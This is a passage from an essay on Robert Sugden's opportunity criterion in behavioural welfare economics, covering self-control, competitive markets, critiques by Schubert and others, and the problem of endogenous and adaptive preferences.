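Full freedom isn't best in any column, and no weighting of the two moods makes it best. Someone who judges by Joe's preferences, or by any weighted sum of them, will therefore want to take away one of his options. On this view, Joe has lost £2 and gained nothing.

### Owning every choice

Sugden objects that these methods identify Joe with a set of stable preferences, or a mixture of two sets, and then try to satisfy it. Sugden instead thinks of Joe as whoever he is over time. On the first day Joe wanted to buy and he bought, and on the second he wanted to sell and he sold. He can admit that he is £2 poorer without blaming weakness of will or another self. Sugden calls such a person a responsible agent, someone who treats her past, present and future choices as her own, whatever preferences lie behind them.

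He also gives a formal version of the idea. One outcome weakly dominates another if Joe would like it at least as much in every mood he might be in. Write this as v ≥\* w. The relation then extends from outcomes to menus:

R ≥\* S if and only if, for every w in S, there is some v in R with v ≥\* w

Menu R is at least as good as menu S if R has a match for everything on S. If Joe chooses in stages, the items on his first menu are menus for the next day, and the economist applies the same rule to each stage, working back from the last day.

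Never buying the ticket dominates buying and then selling it, but Joe never has to choose between these two. On the first day he can go without the ticket, or buy it and decide later whether to keep it. If he buys it, on the second day he can keep it or sell it for £9. On each day he might want either option, so each is worth having. By this rule, being free to buy and sell is better than being free only to buy, which is better than being free to do neither.

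The rule also implies that a chance to bind oneself has no value. Suppose Joe can first choose whether to give up his right to sell, his right to buy, or neither. Keeping both rights dominates the two restricted problems, so being able to choose a restriction adds nothing. If Ulysses were a responsible agent in this sense, he would gain nothing from having ropes on board.

Sugden excludes from the result cases in which a person disowns a passing preference, such as one she has when drunk. He suggests treating her transient self as a separate player in a game. He has also conceded, in his response to six comments on his work, that his doubts about how often people admit to self-control problems were perhaps too casual.

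The loss is harder to accept when it is repeated. If the draw were delayed and Joe faced the same offers for 100 days, he would buy and sell about 25 times and lose about £50 on a ticket with an expected value of £10. A responsible agent could still accept every one of those trades as their own. But Joe might well wish, on seeing his bank balance, that someone had stopped him. It would then be unclear whether he still accepted the trades as his own or had begun to disown one of his moods.

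### What competition does to a money pump

The size of Joe's loss depends on the gap between £11 and £9, which competing traders have a reason to narrow. In *The opportunity criterion*, Sugden (2004) modelled an exchange economy in which rational traders compete to profit from inconsistent consumers. He proved that in equilibrium the economy satisfies an opportunity criterion for markets, and suggested that the overall effect of money pumps under competition may be benign.

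A small market shows why. Suppose 100 people each own an apple and some money, and half of them are hungry at any time. A person who has just eaten will sell her apple for anything above £1, and a hungry one will pay up to £3 for an extra apple. The first trader to notice this buys at £1.10 and sells at £2.90. Anyone who sells to him after lunch and buys back before dinner loses £1.80. A rival can win his customers by buying at £1.50 and selling at £2.50, and still make £1 on each apple. If more traders join in and trading costs nothing, the two prices meet, say at £2. People can then sell after lunch and buy back before dinner without a loss. Tom also loses nothing if each fruit has a single price, because whatever he pays on one swap he gets back on the others.

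The criterion requires a market to clear, meaning that what some people choose to sell matches what others choose to buy. The market must also leave out no feasible combination of trades that everyone involved might want to make. To decide what people might want, Sugden assumes only that they prefer more money to less if everything else is the same. A trade is dominated for someone who could have ended up with the same goods and more money.

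Suppose apples cost £2 and Priya complains that the market didn't let her sell two apples to Sam at some other total price.

| Price for both apples | Priya, selling | Sam, buying |
|---|---|---|
| £3 | Dominated: she can get £4 | Would like it |
| £4 | Available | Available |
| £5 | Would like it | Dominated: he can pay £4 |

If the market doesn't offer a deal, Priya or Sam would have no reason to accept it. The argument extends to any number of people and goods. If we use market prices to value everything each person gains and gives up, the gains and losses in any exchange within a group add up to zero, because whatever one person gains, another gives up. If everyone breaks even, the market already offers the deal or something better. Otherwise, somebody comes out behind and could have done better by trading at market prices.

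The proof assumes nothing about what Priya and Sam prefer except that they like money, so it holds even if their tastes change by the hour. It also assumes that some price clears the market. Sugden (2016), in *Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity*, shows that such a price exists if demand changes smoothly with prices and people don't lose interest in money when other prices become extreme. Without a theory of rational preference, he can defend these conditions only as plausible generalisations about behaviour. He also notes that the criterion doesn't deal with how wealth is distributed. If Sam owns almost nothing, the market can satisfy the criterion and still leave him with very few options.

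### Selling wine to one's later self

Prices can also vary over time, and traders can profit by predicting changes of taste that consumers don't foresee. McQuillin and Sugden (2012) study such markets in *How the market responds to dynamically inconsistent preferences*. In *Paternalism and entrepreneurship*, Sugden works through their example of an economy with many identical consumers and two periods. Each consumer starts with one unit of wine and one unit of "money", which stands for everything else he might consume. In the first period, he divides his spending equally between the two periods and plans to spend a quarter of each period's budget on wine and the rest on other things. In the second period, he wants to spend three-quarters on wine.

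| | Without traders | With traders |
|---|---|---|
| Price of wine, period 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Price of wine, period 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Consumption in period 1 | 0.5 money, 0.5 wine | 0.75 money, 0.25 wine |
| Consumption in period 2 | 0.5 money, 0.5 wine | 0.25 money, 0.75 wine |

Without traders, all the consumers want to sell wine in period 1 and buy it in period 2, so the price has to fall and then rise until each is content to keep what he has. With traders, those who expect the price to rise buy wine early to sell later, and competition among them makes the price 1 in both periods. They buy half a unit of wine from each consumer in period 1 and sell it back to him at the same price in period 2, so in effect he trades with himself.

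Sugden compares the traders to the owner of a seaside café. In his example, Sugden plans on Friday to spend a sunny Saturday cleaning his patio, but goes to the beach instead. The café still has crab sandwiches because the owner read the forecast and guessed that people like him would turn up. She catered for what he would want when he arrived rather than what he had planned. But Sugden recognises that a stall selling cinnamon buns to travellers on their way to buy fruit does the same.

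Whether the wine drinker gains depends on which of his preferences one uses. By his period 2 preferences, his period 2 consumption has a utility of −0.56 with traders and −0.69 without them, so the traders help. (The numbers are negative because Sugden uses logarithms of quantities below one.) But in period 1 he wanted to drink little wine in period 2. By his period 1 preferences, his consumption over both periods has a utility of −0.84 with traders and −0.69 without them. Anyone who sides with the planner can fairly say that the traders have made the drinker worse off.

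McQuillin and Sugden avoid this verdict by dividing up responsibility. The period 1 self decides what to consume now and what to hand on, and accepts that the period 2 self may use what it inherits as it likes. If the first self judges only what it hands on, it too is better off with traders (−0.56 compared with −0.69). This result depends on assuming that the person is a responsible agent in this sense. The theorem shows that competitive markets let a person get what he wants at each moment, provided he will pay for it then. The model assumes that his earlier wishes about later consumption should carry no weight, so the theorem can't establish this.

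### Opportunities for every group

One person's options depend on how other people use theirs. If Priya's neighbours start baking apple pies, apples become more expensive and Sam can afford fewer. Sugden therefore judges a market by what groups of people can achieve through trade with one another, which he calls interactive opportunity, rather than by whether it enlarges everyone's opportunity set at once.

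The criterion for markets applied only to the group of all consumers. The Strong Interactive Opportunity Criterion applies the same test to every group, however small, using only what its members own at the start. For a group of one, each person must be able to keep what she began with, or do better. Suppose an official takes £2 from Priya and gives it to Sam, and then lets everyone trade at market prices. This meets the earlier criterion but not the strong one, because Priya can no longer keep her original holdings. If the economist treats what people own after the transfer as their starting point, the market meets both criteria. The strong criterion therefore protects people's initial holdings but doesn't show that anyone was entitled to them.

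Every competitive equilibrium satisfies the strong criterion, but in a small economy other arrangements can satisfy it too. Suppose that only Priya and Sam trade. Priya may sell apples at £3 or buy them at £1, while Sam may buy at £3 or sell at £1. These rules satisfy the criterion, because whichever way apples change hands, both face the same price. Now add a second person with Sam's options. If Sam or the newcomer sold the other an apple for £2, the seller would get £2 instead of £1 and the buyer would pay £2 instead of £3. The rules don't allow this trade, so they no longer satisfy the criterion. Sugden also proved a partial converse. As an economy grows by adding copies of everyone in it, the only arrangements that still satisfy the criterion are almost the same as a market with a single price for each good.

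This result is striking given its weak assumptions about preferences. But it concerns an economy in which people only exchange things they already own, at prices they can see. It does not describe a market in which sellers hide their prices behind confusing tariffs.

### How much the criteria can compare

The individual criterion ranks two menus only when one contains the other. Suppose apples cost £1 in the north of a country and £3 in the south, and a barrier prevents trade between them. Hanna, a northerner, owns four apples and £4. She could turn these into eight apples and no money, or £8 and no apples. When the barrier comes down, the price settles at £2 everywhere, and she could have six apples or £12. She has gained some options and lost others, so she can't use the criterion to judge whether the change is in her interest.

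Sugden replies that critics who make this complaint consider only individual opportunity. But Bernheim raised a related problem for the strong criterion, that an economy either satisfies it or doesn't. With the barrier in place, the country as a whole fails the criterion, which doesn't show how far the country falls short or whether a partial reform would help. Sugden acknowledges this limitation and sketches an extension. For each group, he collects all the feasible exchanges among its members that are either available to them or dominated for at least one of them. Interactive opportunity increases if these collections grow.

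With this extension, Sugden can say that removing the barrier increases opportunity. A northerner who could get only £1 for an apple at home can now sell it for £2 to a southerner who used to pay £3. No group loses opportunity by this measure, because in a competitive equilibrium every feasible exchange is either available or dominated. Yet a northerner with £6 and no apples could once buy six and can now buy only three. This doesn't count as a lost opportunity for her and her former sellers as a group, because the sellers can now get £2 an apple and would have no reason to accept £1.

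One way to protect people like her is to require that a reform also let everyone keep the choices they made before it. Suppose Hanna used to buy one apple from a neighbour with the same holdings, ending up with five apples and £3. At the new price this bundle costs £13, but her holdings are worth only £12. The neighbour ended up with three apples and £5, which now costs £11. If the government moves £1 from the neighbour to Hanna, both can have what they had before, and anything else they choose is their own responsibility. However, the neighbour can no longer keep the four apples and £4 she began with. To satisfy the strong criterion as well, the economist has to treat what people held after their old trades as their starting point.

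Sugden's extension still can't rank some pairs of policies. If one proposed law bans selling apples and another bans selling pears, each allows exchanges that the other prevents, so neither increases interactive opportunity relative to the other. Roberto Fumagalli argues that methods based on opportunities are no more informative than those based on preferences. On some questions they are less informative. Joe never takes liquorice when he could have cake, so Bernheim and Rangel can say that replacing the liquorice with cake would be better for him. The individual criterion doesn't rank the two menus, because each has something the other lacks.

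Bernheim also suspected that Sugden's criterion would often fail to rank options, as P\* does when choices conflict. Sugden answers that the strong criterion, unlike P\*, uses people's actual choices only to check that the market clears. An economist can therefore say that opening trade between north and south increases opportunity however erratic the shoppers are, but only because she makes no claim about whether they are better off.

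If Joe can reach the cake and the fruit equally easily whichever is in front, he has the same options either way, so the individual criterion gives the cafeteria director no reason to put one of them first. But it does give her a reason not to take the cake away.

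## Would people agree to be served by more opportunity?

A planner who sees Joe £50 poorer after trading lottery tickets may decide that fewer options would serve him better. Sugden answers that he has to convince Joe and everyone else, rather than the planner. He recommends more opportunity to them as a standard for public policy, so each of them has to be able to accept it. His critics doubt that people would accept this standard.

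### Advice to citizens

Economists often address their recommendations to an imaginary government that wants to maximise welfare and has the power to do so. The American economist James Buchanan criticised this as advising a benevolent despot, and usually credited the criticism to the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell.

In 1896 Wicksell proposed that people should decide at the same time whether to build a public project and how to split its cost. Suppose a footbridge costs £900, and three households would pay at most £500, £300 and £200 for it. Those sums add up to £1,000, so a planner might build the bridge and charge each household £300, which would leave the third household £100 worse off. Under Wicksell's approach, the households look for shares they would all accept, such as £450, £270 and £180.

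In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Gordon Tullock treated collective decisions as a kind of exchange from which everyone can gain. Sugden explains in *Can a Humean be a Contractarian?* (2009) that Buchanan thought a government's job was to carry out such exchanges, not to maximise social welfare. Sugden accepts that real politics can't rest entirely on unanimous agreement but finds the approach a useful guide.

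If the government is the citizens' agent, a citizen has reason to be wary of letting it act on claims about what he prefers, because whoever judges his preferences can use that judgement to overrule his choices. In *What should economists do now?* (2019), Sugden says that over five years he has chosen coffee over Coke hundreds of times and, as far as he remembers, has never chosen Coke. A planner could safely predict that he won't want a Coke tomorrow. But he can still ask for it to stay on the menu in case he wants it one day, without having to give anyone a reason. Sugden sums up this attitude with "Don't tread on me", a slogan Buchanan admired from a banner of the American War of Independence.

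The 30-year-old choosing a pension can want the larger one for the same reason. But the pension analogy is less persuasive for a client who fears what she will do with the money. If she expects a fraudster to talk her out of a lump sum, she may ask for a monthly income that she can't exchange for cash, even though the lump sum would give her more options.

John Rawls also justified principles by agreement, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but the people who agree are imaginary. They choose rules for their society in what he called the original position, without knowing their own wealth, talents or aims in life, so nobody can tilt the rules in her own favour. Sunstein likes this approach because it sets aside morally irrelevant facts that can distort people's judgements. Sugden distrusts it for much the same reason. He thinks Rawls's parties are related to real people in the same way that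 the inner rational agent is related to Joe. He does value Rawls's idea of society as a cooperative venture for mutual advantage, and Rawls's concern with whether people could go on supporting its principles once they lived under them.

Unlike people in the original position, Sugden's citizens know who they are. This makes their agreement more relevant to them, but it also gives more power to people who start with more. A landowner can refuse any rule that would make her lose land, but in the original position she would have to consider that she may own nothing.

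An economist who advises citizens can still recommend correcting mistakes they admit to. In Sugden's example, most insurance customers would probably admit that they don't read all the small print when they renew a policy. So they might approve of a regulator that works out which clauses matter most and makes insurers display them prominently.

### Schubert's case for binding oneself

Schubert (2015) argues that Sugden's responsible agent, who never wants self-constraint, is a poor role model for people deciding which rules to accept. He thinks self-command and self-constraint differ only in degree. Someone who wants to stop eating biscuits at night can resolve not to eat them, put them on a high shelf, stop buying them, or ask her flatmate to lock them away. Each step makes the biscuits harder to get, but the flatmate may give in to pleading and a nearby shop may be open. It is hard to say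 at which step she stops relying on her will and starts relying on a restriction.

Schubert also accuses Sugden of favouring the impulsive self by letting people act on whatever they want at the time. He considers this as arbitrary as favouring the planner. Markets can give the impulsive self a further advantage. As Sugden points out, competition will give paying customers ways to bind themselves, and also ways to escape. If one firm sells a box with a time lock, another can sell a tool that opens it. Some restrictions will therefore work only if the law bans the sale of ways around them.

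Schubert thinks people want to manage how their preferences develop, as well as satisfy the ones they have. He proposes judging institutions by "opportunity to learn", meaning whether they let people try out and acquire new preferences. Under this standard, people may bind themselves as long as they can reverse the arrangement and it harms nobody else. Consistent with this standard, Dold and Schubert (2018) later described the person as a unified self constituted by its capacity to keep learning new preferences and reflecting on them.

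The condition that people can reverse the arrangement has to allow for a delay. If the flatmate unlocks the cupboard whenever she is asked, the lock won't help with a craving at eleven at night. The cupboard has to stay locked long enough for the craving to pass, perhaps until the morning after the request.

### Sugden's reply

Schubert describes the responsible agent as giving her future preferences "unconditional endorsement". Sugden considers this misleading, because the agent is only leaving later decisions to her future self. She may then act on a whim, deliberate about what she has most reason to do, or follow a taste she has spent years cultivating. So a responsible agent can still pursue self-development.

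This is a fair correction, but people who delegate often set limits. A manager who may spend up to £5,000 without asking is still the company's delegate. Delegation explains how a person can respect her later self's judgement, but not why she should leave every decision to it.

Sugden accepts that it is reasonable to ask how sharp the line is between self-command and self-constraint. But he thinks public policy raises the separate question of whether the law should enforce a restriction on someone who no longer wants it, on the grounds that she chose it or wanted it earlier. A woman who hides her own biscuits doesn't raise that question, because she needs nothing from the law.

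He also doubts that people bind themselves to keep learning. Someone trying to give up alcohol is probably thinking more about liver disease than about learning. He asks whether a person would rather do her weekly shopping at a supermarket, which sells everything she normally buys and a wide range of things she could try, or at a niche shop, which sells only a few esoteric products she has never used. Most people would surely choose the supermarket. This is a good reason to reject Schubert's suggestion of replacing ordinary opportunity with opportunity to learn, but the two could still be used together. Sugden adds that a market that meets his criterion already lets people try any product if they are willing to pay what it costs to supply.

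He concedes that it was perhaps a mistake to present the responsible agent so uncritically as an ideal, and to link her with a criterion he was recommending to everyone. He also accepts that the opportunity criterion may need amending before people would generally agree to it for problems of self-control, though he doesn't say how he would amend it. He still regards these problems as exceptional.

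### Testing both standards on cooling-off periods

Some laws give people time to change their minds. Suppose Tom buys a £600 exercise bike from a persuasive door-to-door salesman on Monday and regrets it on Wednesday. If the sale is final, the law holds Tom to Monday's wish over Wednesday's. Ordinary contracts often do this, and the usual justification is that someone else is relying on the deal. A right to cancel within two weeks would give Tom another option on Wednesday.

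That option makes each bike more expensive. Suppose customers return one bike in five and each return costs the seller £60. He then pays for one return for every four bikes customers keep, so he has to charge £15 more for each.

| Rule | What Tom can choose on Monday, besides not buying |
|---|---|
| No right to cancel | £600, final |
| A right that nobody can waive | £615, with two weeks to return the bike |
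| A right that buyers can waive | Either deal |

Sugden's individual criterion doesn't rank the first two rules, because each gives Tom a deal he can't get under the other. It favours the third rule, which offers both deals. But a salesman who can talk Tom into buying a bike can probably also talk him into signing a waiver.

Schubert's standard gives more support to a right that nobody can waive. The right gives Tom two weeks to find out whether he likes exercising at home, and his money back if he doesn't. But Tom never asked to lose the £600 deal, so he isn't binding himself.

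A voluntary ban on gambling is closer to what Schubert has in mind. Suppose Leo asks every casino in the country to turn him away, and can withdraw the request only by giving a week's notice. He chose the restriction, he can reverse it, and nobody else loses anything except the casinos, which lose his business. But by the opportunity criterion, being able to sign up is worth nothing to him. If he turns up at a casino on Saturday night and the owner wants to let him in, the ban prevents an exchange they both want. Schubert's standard handles this case better. Sugden could reach the same verdict by treating Leo as an exception, but he would need a rule for deciding who counts as one.

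Neither standard clearly supports making every gambler give a week's notice before each visit. Most gamblers never asked for this restriction, and it would block many exchanges. Its supporters would have to persuade gamblers that they bet on impulse more than they would like, much as Sugden would first persuade insurance customers that they don't read the small print. The law could also let people exempt themselves with a week's notice, so that a gambler who never bets on impulse would wait only once.

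### Wanting liberty in order to change

Buchanan treated the wish to develop one's preferences as central. In 1964 he wrote that if he knew what he wanted, a computer could make all his choices for him (quoted in Essential Scholars' *Essential James Buchanan*, 2023). If he didn't know, no computer could work out his utility function, because it did not really exist.

In *Natural and Artifactual Man* (1979), Buchanan argued that people partly make themselves through what they choose. Someone who pays for an education, or studies music to appreciate it, is investing in becoming a different person. Buchanan concluded that a man wants liberty "to become the man he wants to become", not to maximise his utility. He went further than Schubert on self-constraint, since he approved of restrictions that a person imposes on himself and cannot later undo.

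Sugden follows Buchanan on most points but thinks he was wrong to make self-creation the reason for valuing liberty, because a contractarian has to give each person a reason that this person accepts. When Sugden went to university at eighteen, he was excited to be free of parents and schoolteachers and looked forward to new challenges and a comfortable income, but he doesn't recall trying to change his preferences. On Buchanan's account, it is unclear why he should have wanted to be free, and a planner might even conclude that liberty is wasted on people who make no effort to improve themselves.

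Dold and Rizzo, in *The limits of opportunity-only* (2021), quote an interview in which Sugden says he has never felt a desire to change himself and has a hunch that most people don't. He may be wrong about most people, but his objection to Buchanan requires only that some people are like him, since a contractarian argument is meant for everyone. The same reasoning counts against the responsible agent, because many people don't wish to be like her either.

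Sugden suggests that Buchanan should have separated his advice to citizens about their own interests from his personal picture of a good society. Sugden could likewise recommend more opportunity to anyone who wants it, and offer the responsible agent as his own ideal.

### Feeling in charge of a choice

A larger menu can leave a person less in control of what she chooses. Dold and Rizzo argue that people care about opportunity but also about agency, which is their sense that they are competent and that their choices are their own. They agree with Sugden that choice overload may not be severe in many real settings, but they worry more that new options can change how people see the old ones.

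Suppose a shop sells one pair of headphones for £40 and a better pair for £90. It then adds a third pair, which costs £95 and is slightly worse than the £90 pair. Hardly anyone buys the new pair, but it makes the £90 pair look like good value, so more customers choose that one (the decoy effect). No customer has lost an option, so the individual criterion gives no reason to object. Yet a customer who found out why she had spent £90 might wish the shop had never stocked the third pair.

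Amartya Sen distinguishes two sides of freedom that help describe her complaint. The opportunity side is what a person can achieve, and the process side is whether she controls how it comes about. For example, someone at a meeting may want to speak for herself even though she knows another person could express her views better.

*Taking psychology seriously*, an article about Sugden's criterion, concludes that people need "agentic capabilities" in addition to options, including the ability to compare options and to reflect on their own preferences. A government might therefore teach people to make decisions instead of steering them. Dold's *Individual Agency in Behavioral Public Policy* discusses the new knowledge problems that such policies face. With the video about compound interest, for example, a government could easily mistake the appeal of the video's rhetoric for better understanding.

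Sugden agrees that a sense of competence and autonomy matters to most people's well-being. But he compares it to health, which people can pursue by using the options they have. Someone who values agency can take a more interesting job for less pay, and an economist doesn't need to tell her whether she should. This argument works well for jobs but is less convincing for the headphones, because the customer can't use her options to avoid a decoy she hasn't noticed.

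He admits that his book says little about self-control problems. He also concedes that it overlooks cases in which one person's new options directly weaken other people's sense of agency. This might happen if a new hypermarket changed its customers' tastes and those tastes spread to their neighbours.

### Voting for one thing and buying another

Brennan and Kliemt (2021), in *Sugden's community of advantage*, object that Sugden must either judge society from no one's point of view or rely on non-negotiable norms of mutual respect. Sugden denies the first charge, since he addresses each citizen about her own interests. The second is harder to dismiss, because someone strong enough to take what she wants may ask why she should trade for it, and she may not find more options for everyone an attractive answer.

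Brennan and Kliemt also point to a conflict between Sugden's support for markets and his reliance on agreement. As a contractarian, he should favour arrangements that everyone consents to, but voters dislike policies that rely heavily on markets. Brennan and Kliemt distinguish the electoral preferences people express when they vote from the market preferences they act on when they buy and sell.

How people vote can differ from what they choose for themselves because a single vote hardly ever decides an election. Suppose a tax on flights would cost Priya £100 a year, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that her vote will decide whether it passes. Voting for the tax then costs her a hundredth of a penny on average, so even slight satisfaction from supporting a good cause outweighs that. But if she takes a train that costs £100 more than the flight, she pays the full £100. *Psychological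 dimensions in voter choice* estimates that the desire for material gain matters many thousands of times more in markets than in elections. Holcombe infers that people may vote for outcomes they would not choose if the decision were theirs alone.

Priya's behaviour may also have a simpler explanation. The rule she votes on would make everyone fly less, while her own booking affects only one seat. She can want the rule and still see little point in giving up her flight when nobody else gives up theirs.

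Sugden finds Brennan and Kliemt's account of the difference convincing, and he acknowledges that his advice is for people as buyers and sellers. He does not claim that market preferences have more authority than electoral ones, and he would not impose markets on voters who reject them. This answers the charge that he would override democratic consent, but it weakens his claim that people would agree to his criterion. If the same people want more options when they shop but vote to restrict those options, their agreement depends on the setting in which they are asked. Sugden designed the criterion to work even when people's preferences depend on context, but he still needs people to accept it, and their acceptance may depend on context too.

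## What if the decision-maker shapes the wishes it serves?

Sugden discusses an example from Dold and Rizzo's *The limits of opportunity-only*, in which a new hypermarket could change residents' tastes in a small German town. Suppose people who are used to small shops enjoy chatting at the counter and would vote to keep the shops. After a year with the hypermarket, they are used to one big weekly trip and would hate to go back. Economists call preferences endogenous when the policy, market or system that people use them to judge has helped to produce them.

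The same town might have the opposite problem with a summer festival. When it holds one, the noise makes residents want quiet, and when it doesn't, they are bored.

| The council's choice | After the first option, residents prefer | After the second option, residents prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Small shops or a hypermarket | Small shops | The hypermarket |
| A festival or quiet summers | Quiet summers | The festival |

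As with Aneri's two jobs, residents will later approve of whatever the council decides about shops. They will regret whatever it decides about the summer festival. Neither reaction can help the council choose. If it always gives residents what they want at the time, it will never change the shops, and it will start the festival one year and cancel it the next.

von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, asks how economists can evaluate an economic system with a measuring rod that changes with the system. He believes this difficulty explains why they have held on so stubbornly to the assumption of fixed preferences. Aneri was at least choosing for herself. A council or a company can choose which wishes other people will have, and may profit from the result.

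### Wants that sellers create

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The Affluent Society* (1958) that production in rich countries creates many of the wants it satisfies, through advertising and through people's efforts to keep up with their neighbours. He called this the dependence effect. If a company has to persuade people to want a new breakfast cereal, their purchases are poor evidence that the country needed more cereal. Galbraith thought rich societies therefore produced too many private goods and neglected public services.

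Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that, apart from the innate wants for food, shelter and sex, people learn almost all their wants from those around them. Nobody would want to read novels if nobody had written any, but that doesn't make literature unimportant. He added that no single producer can decide what people will want, because each is only one influence among many.

Hayek is right that a want can matter even if other people created it. But Galbraith needs only the weaker claim that meeting a created want may leave someone no better off than if she had never had it. Suppose an advertisement makes Priya willing to pay £5 for a scented candle she would otherwise have ignored, and she buys it for £3. She has gained £2 judged by her new tastes, but wasted £3 judged by her old ones. If she can't afford the candle, the advertisement has only given her a want she can't satisfy.

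Sugden would say that Priya can value the opportunity to buy the candle, whatever made her want it. He also denies that the advertisement makes the choice any less her own. In his view, a person is autonomous if she feels in control of what she does, even if she hasn't approved of her preferences on reflection. Ordinary psychological mechanisms govern all her choices, and he asks what else could. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Priya was not really choosing, but it doesn't show that the advertisement did her any good.

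David George, in *Preference Pollution* (2001), argues that markets do badly at supplying the preferences people want to have. A man may want crisps and wish he didn't. A company that makes him want them more earns money from selling them but pays nothing for changing his tastes, much as a factory may pay nothing for its smoke. A company that taught him to love lentils might never recover the cost, because he could then buy lentils from anyone.

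Markets do sell some of the preferences people want, such as a taste for opera or wine, because teachers can charge for the lessons. George's argument is stronger where a change of taste comes free with something else. But people's wishes about their own preferences can change too. If the crisp company also persuades the man that loving crisps is part of his charm, he will no longer wish to stop, and by George's standard there will no longer be a problem.

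In *Introducing Virtue Ethics into Normative Economics for Models with Endogenous Preferences*, Bhatt, Ogaki and Yaguchi (2017) propose that economists consider both what people want and whether a change cultivates virtue. A planner could then say that the man had become worse even though he was pleased with himself. But she would have to decide which traits are virtues, and most economists who serve preferences do so to avoid that kind of judgement.

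### The hypermarket's defenders

In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2013) argues for letting the hypermarket open. People tend to value what they are used to, so a majority will often vote against a change that it would later approve of. He thinks a society that decided everything by vote would stagnate. Markets avoid this because entrepreneurs can introduce a product that most people would have rejected, and customers can then change their minds.

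But the residents would also have been content if the hypermarket had stayed away. Their approval would be better evidence of an improvement if they could still go back. Someone who buys a new phone and keeps using it while her old one sits in a drawer has at least compared the two. The town's shoppers may not be able to go back. Suppose the baker has 300 customers and needs 200 to stay open. If 120 switch to the hypermarket, the baker closes and the other 180 have to switch too.

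Sugden finds it entirely credible that residents would vote to preserve the traditional shops and then shop at the hypermarket. He suggests that people may think more about their sense of agency when they vote than when they buy. He adds that residents who fear what the hypermarket will do to their preferences, but can't resist its prices, might want the council to keep it out for the same reason that a recovering drinker might want a minibar without whisky.

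### Content with very little

People also get used to hardship. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster asks why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just society if those wants have shrunk to fit what people can get. He distinguishes the fox from someone who deliberately trains herself to want less, as the Stoics recommended. The fox's preference changes without his noticing, and it may change back as soon as the grapes are within reach.

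Amartya Sen makes a similar point in *On Ethics and Economics* (1987) about a beggar who has learned to take pleasure in small mercies. If he hopes only for a bowl of rice and gets one, all his wants are satisfied, and a planner who looks only at satisfied wants will instead help somebody richer and more disappointed. Sen also cites a survey of widows and widowers near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with about one widow in forty. The widows were probably not that much healthier. They may have come to expect less, although some may have thought it improper to complain.

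Adaptation does not always distort people's judgment. Dialysis patients rate their quality of life more highly than outsiders do, and they presumably know more about it. But using their ratings has the awkward result that the better patients cope, the less a health service will think it worth spending to cure them. A cure that restores perfect health, which scores 1, adds 0.44 to the patients' rating and 0.61 to the outsiders'.

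Sugden's opportunity criterion avoids part of this problem because it doesn't measure contentment. If the beggar has nowhere else to go, he has few opportunities, however cheerful he is. If he could take a job or a room but doesn't want either, Sugden answers that he remains free to take one if he changes his mind. Schubert objects that the beggar may no longer be able to change his mind. Someone who has never lived any other way may be unable to imagine wanting to live differently.

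Which of them is right varies from one beggar to another, and an outsider can't tell just by looking at the options. A charity could offer the man a room for a month and let him return to the street afterwards. The month might change his tastes, so his verdict wouldn't be neutral, but he would at least have lived both ways. Sugden could support this offer because it adds an option, and Schubert could because it helps the man learn. If he refused to try the room, Sugden would leave him alone, while Schubert would have reason to keep looking for ways to restore his ability to consider it.

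### Counting changes in taste as gains or losses

Some economists have tried to include changes of taste in the calculation. *A Radical Analysis of Welfare Economics and Individual Development* (Gintis, 1972) was an early attempt. In 1974 Gintis took up welfare criteria for education, which changes what students want as well as what they can earn. Albert and Hahnel write in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics* that Gintis thought economists who judge institutions only by how well they satisfy today's preferences are biased towards material production. He imagined a society that cared mainly about spiritual growth. Its experts would study in detail which institutions promote that growth, assume that people could meet their material needs in informal groups, and end up recommending a traditional society without industry.

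Albert and Hahnel propose a correction modelled on the theory of human capital, which treats education as an investment. Suppose a piano lesson bores a girl, which lowers her utility by 4 units, but makes each of the next ten concerts she attends worth 1 unit more to her. An economist who ignores changing tastes records a loss of 4, but the correction adds the 10 units from the concerts, for a net gain of 6.

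This works only if the economist can measure the girl's earlier and later enjoyment on the same scale. Her own choices will reflect the gain only if she foresees how the lessons will change her. Even then, a sensible person will cultivate tastes she expects to be able to satisfy. In a country that builds only football pitches, parents will do well to teach their children to love football. An economist who applies the correction will rightly count this as a good investment, but the correction doesn't show whether the government should have built some tennis courts.

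### When improvements lead somewhere

Von Weizsäcker instead tries to show that some kinds of preference change leave room for consistent judgements about what is better. He calls preferences adaptive if they meet this condition:

if y ≻<sub>x</sub> x, then y ≻<sub>y</sub> x

Here y ≻<sub>x</sub> x means that someone used to x prefers y to x. The condition requires that if someone who lives in Berlin would rather live in Paris, she still prefers Paris once she has moved and settled in. The festival violates the condition because residents stop wanting it once they have it.

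Suppose a woman's taste in curry depends on what she is used to.

| What she is used to | Her ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Mild | Medium, mild, hot |
| Medium | Hot, medium, mild |
| Hot | Hot, medium, mild |

Someone used to mild curry will refuse a hot one. But she will welcome a medium curry and, once she is used to that, a hot one. She would never choose to take these steps in reverse. Von Weizsäcker therefore suggests that hot curry is, in a sense, better for her than mild, because she can get there from mild by steps that each seem like an improvement when she takes them.

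This would be useless if such steps could lead in a circle. Albert and Hahnel quote a fantasy of Elster's about a landscape that changes as he walks, so that he can get from any point to any other without going uphill. Adaptive preferences alone don't rule out such a circle. In an example of von Weizsäcker's, applied here to holidays, a family used to the seaside prefers the mountains, a family used to the mountains prefers the city, and a family used to the city prefers the seaside. After each change, the family still prefers its new holiday to the last one, yet after three such improvements it is back at the seaside.

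He proves that circles can't occur if three further conditions hold. Small changes in the goods or in a person's tastes must not suddenly reverse a clear preference, more of everything must be better, and there are limits on how the preferences that go with different habits can differ. The full proof is long, but he gives a short one for a special case, in which people get the most utility from anything once they are used to it. Write U(x, y) for the utility of x to someone who is used to y. Each improvement from x₀ to x₁ to x₂ then gives

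U(x₀, x₀) < U(x₁, x₀) ≤ U(x₁, x₁) < U(x₂, x₁) ≤ U(x₂, x₂)

Utility rises whenever she moves to something she prefers, and it doesn't fall as she gets used to what she chose, so she can't return to where she started.

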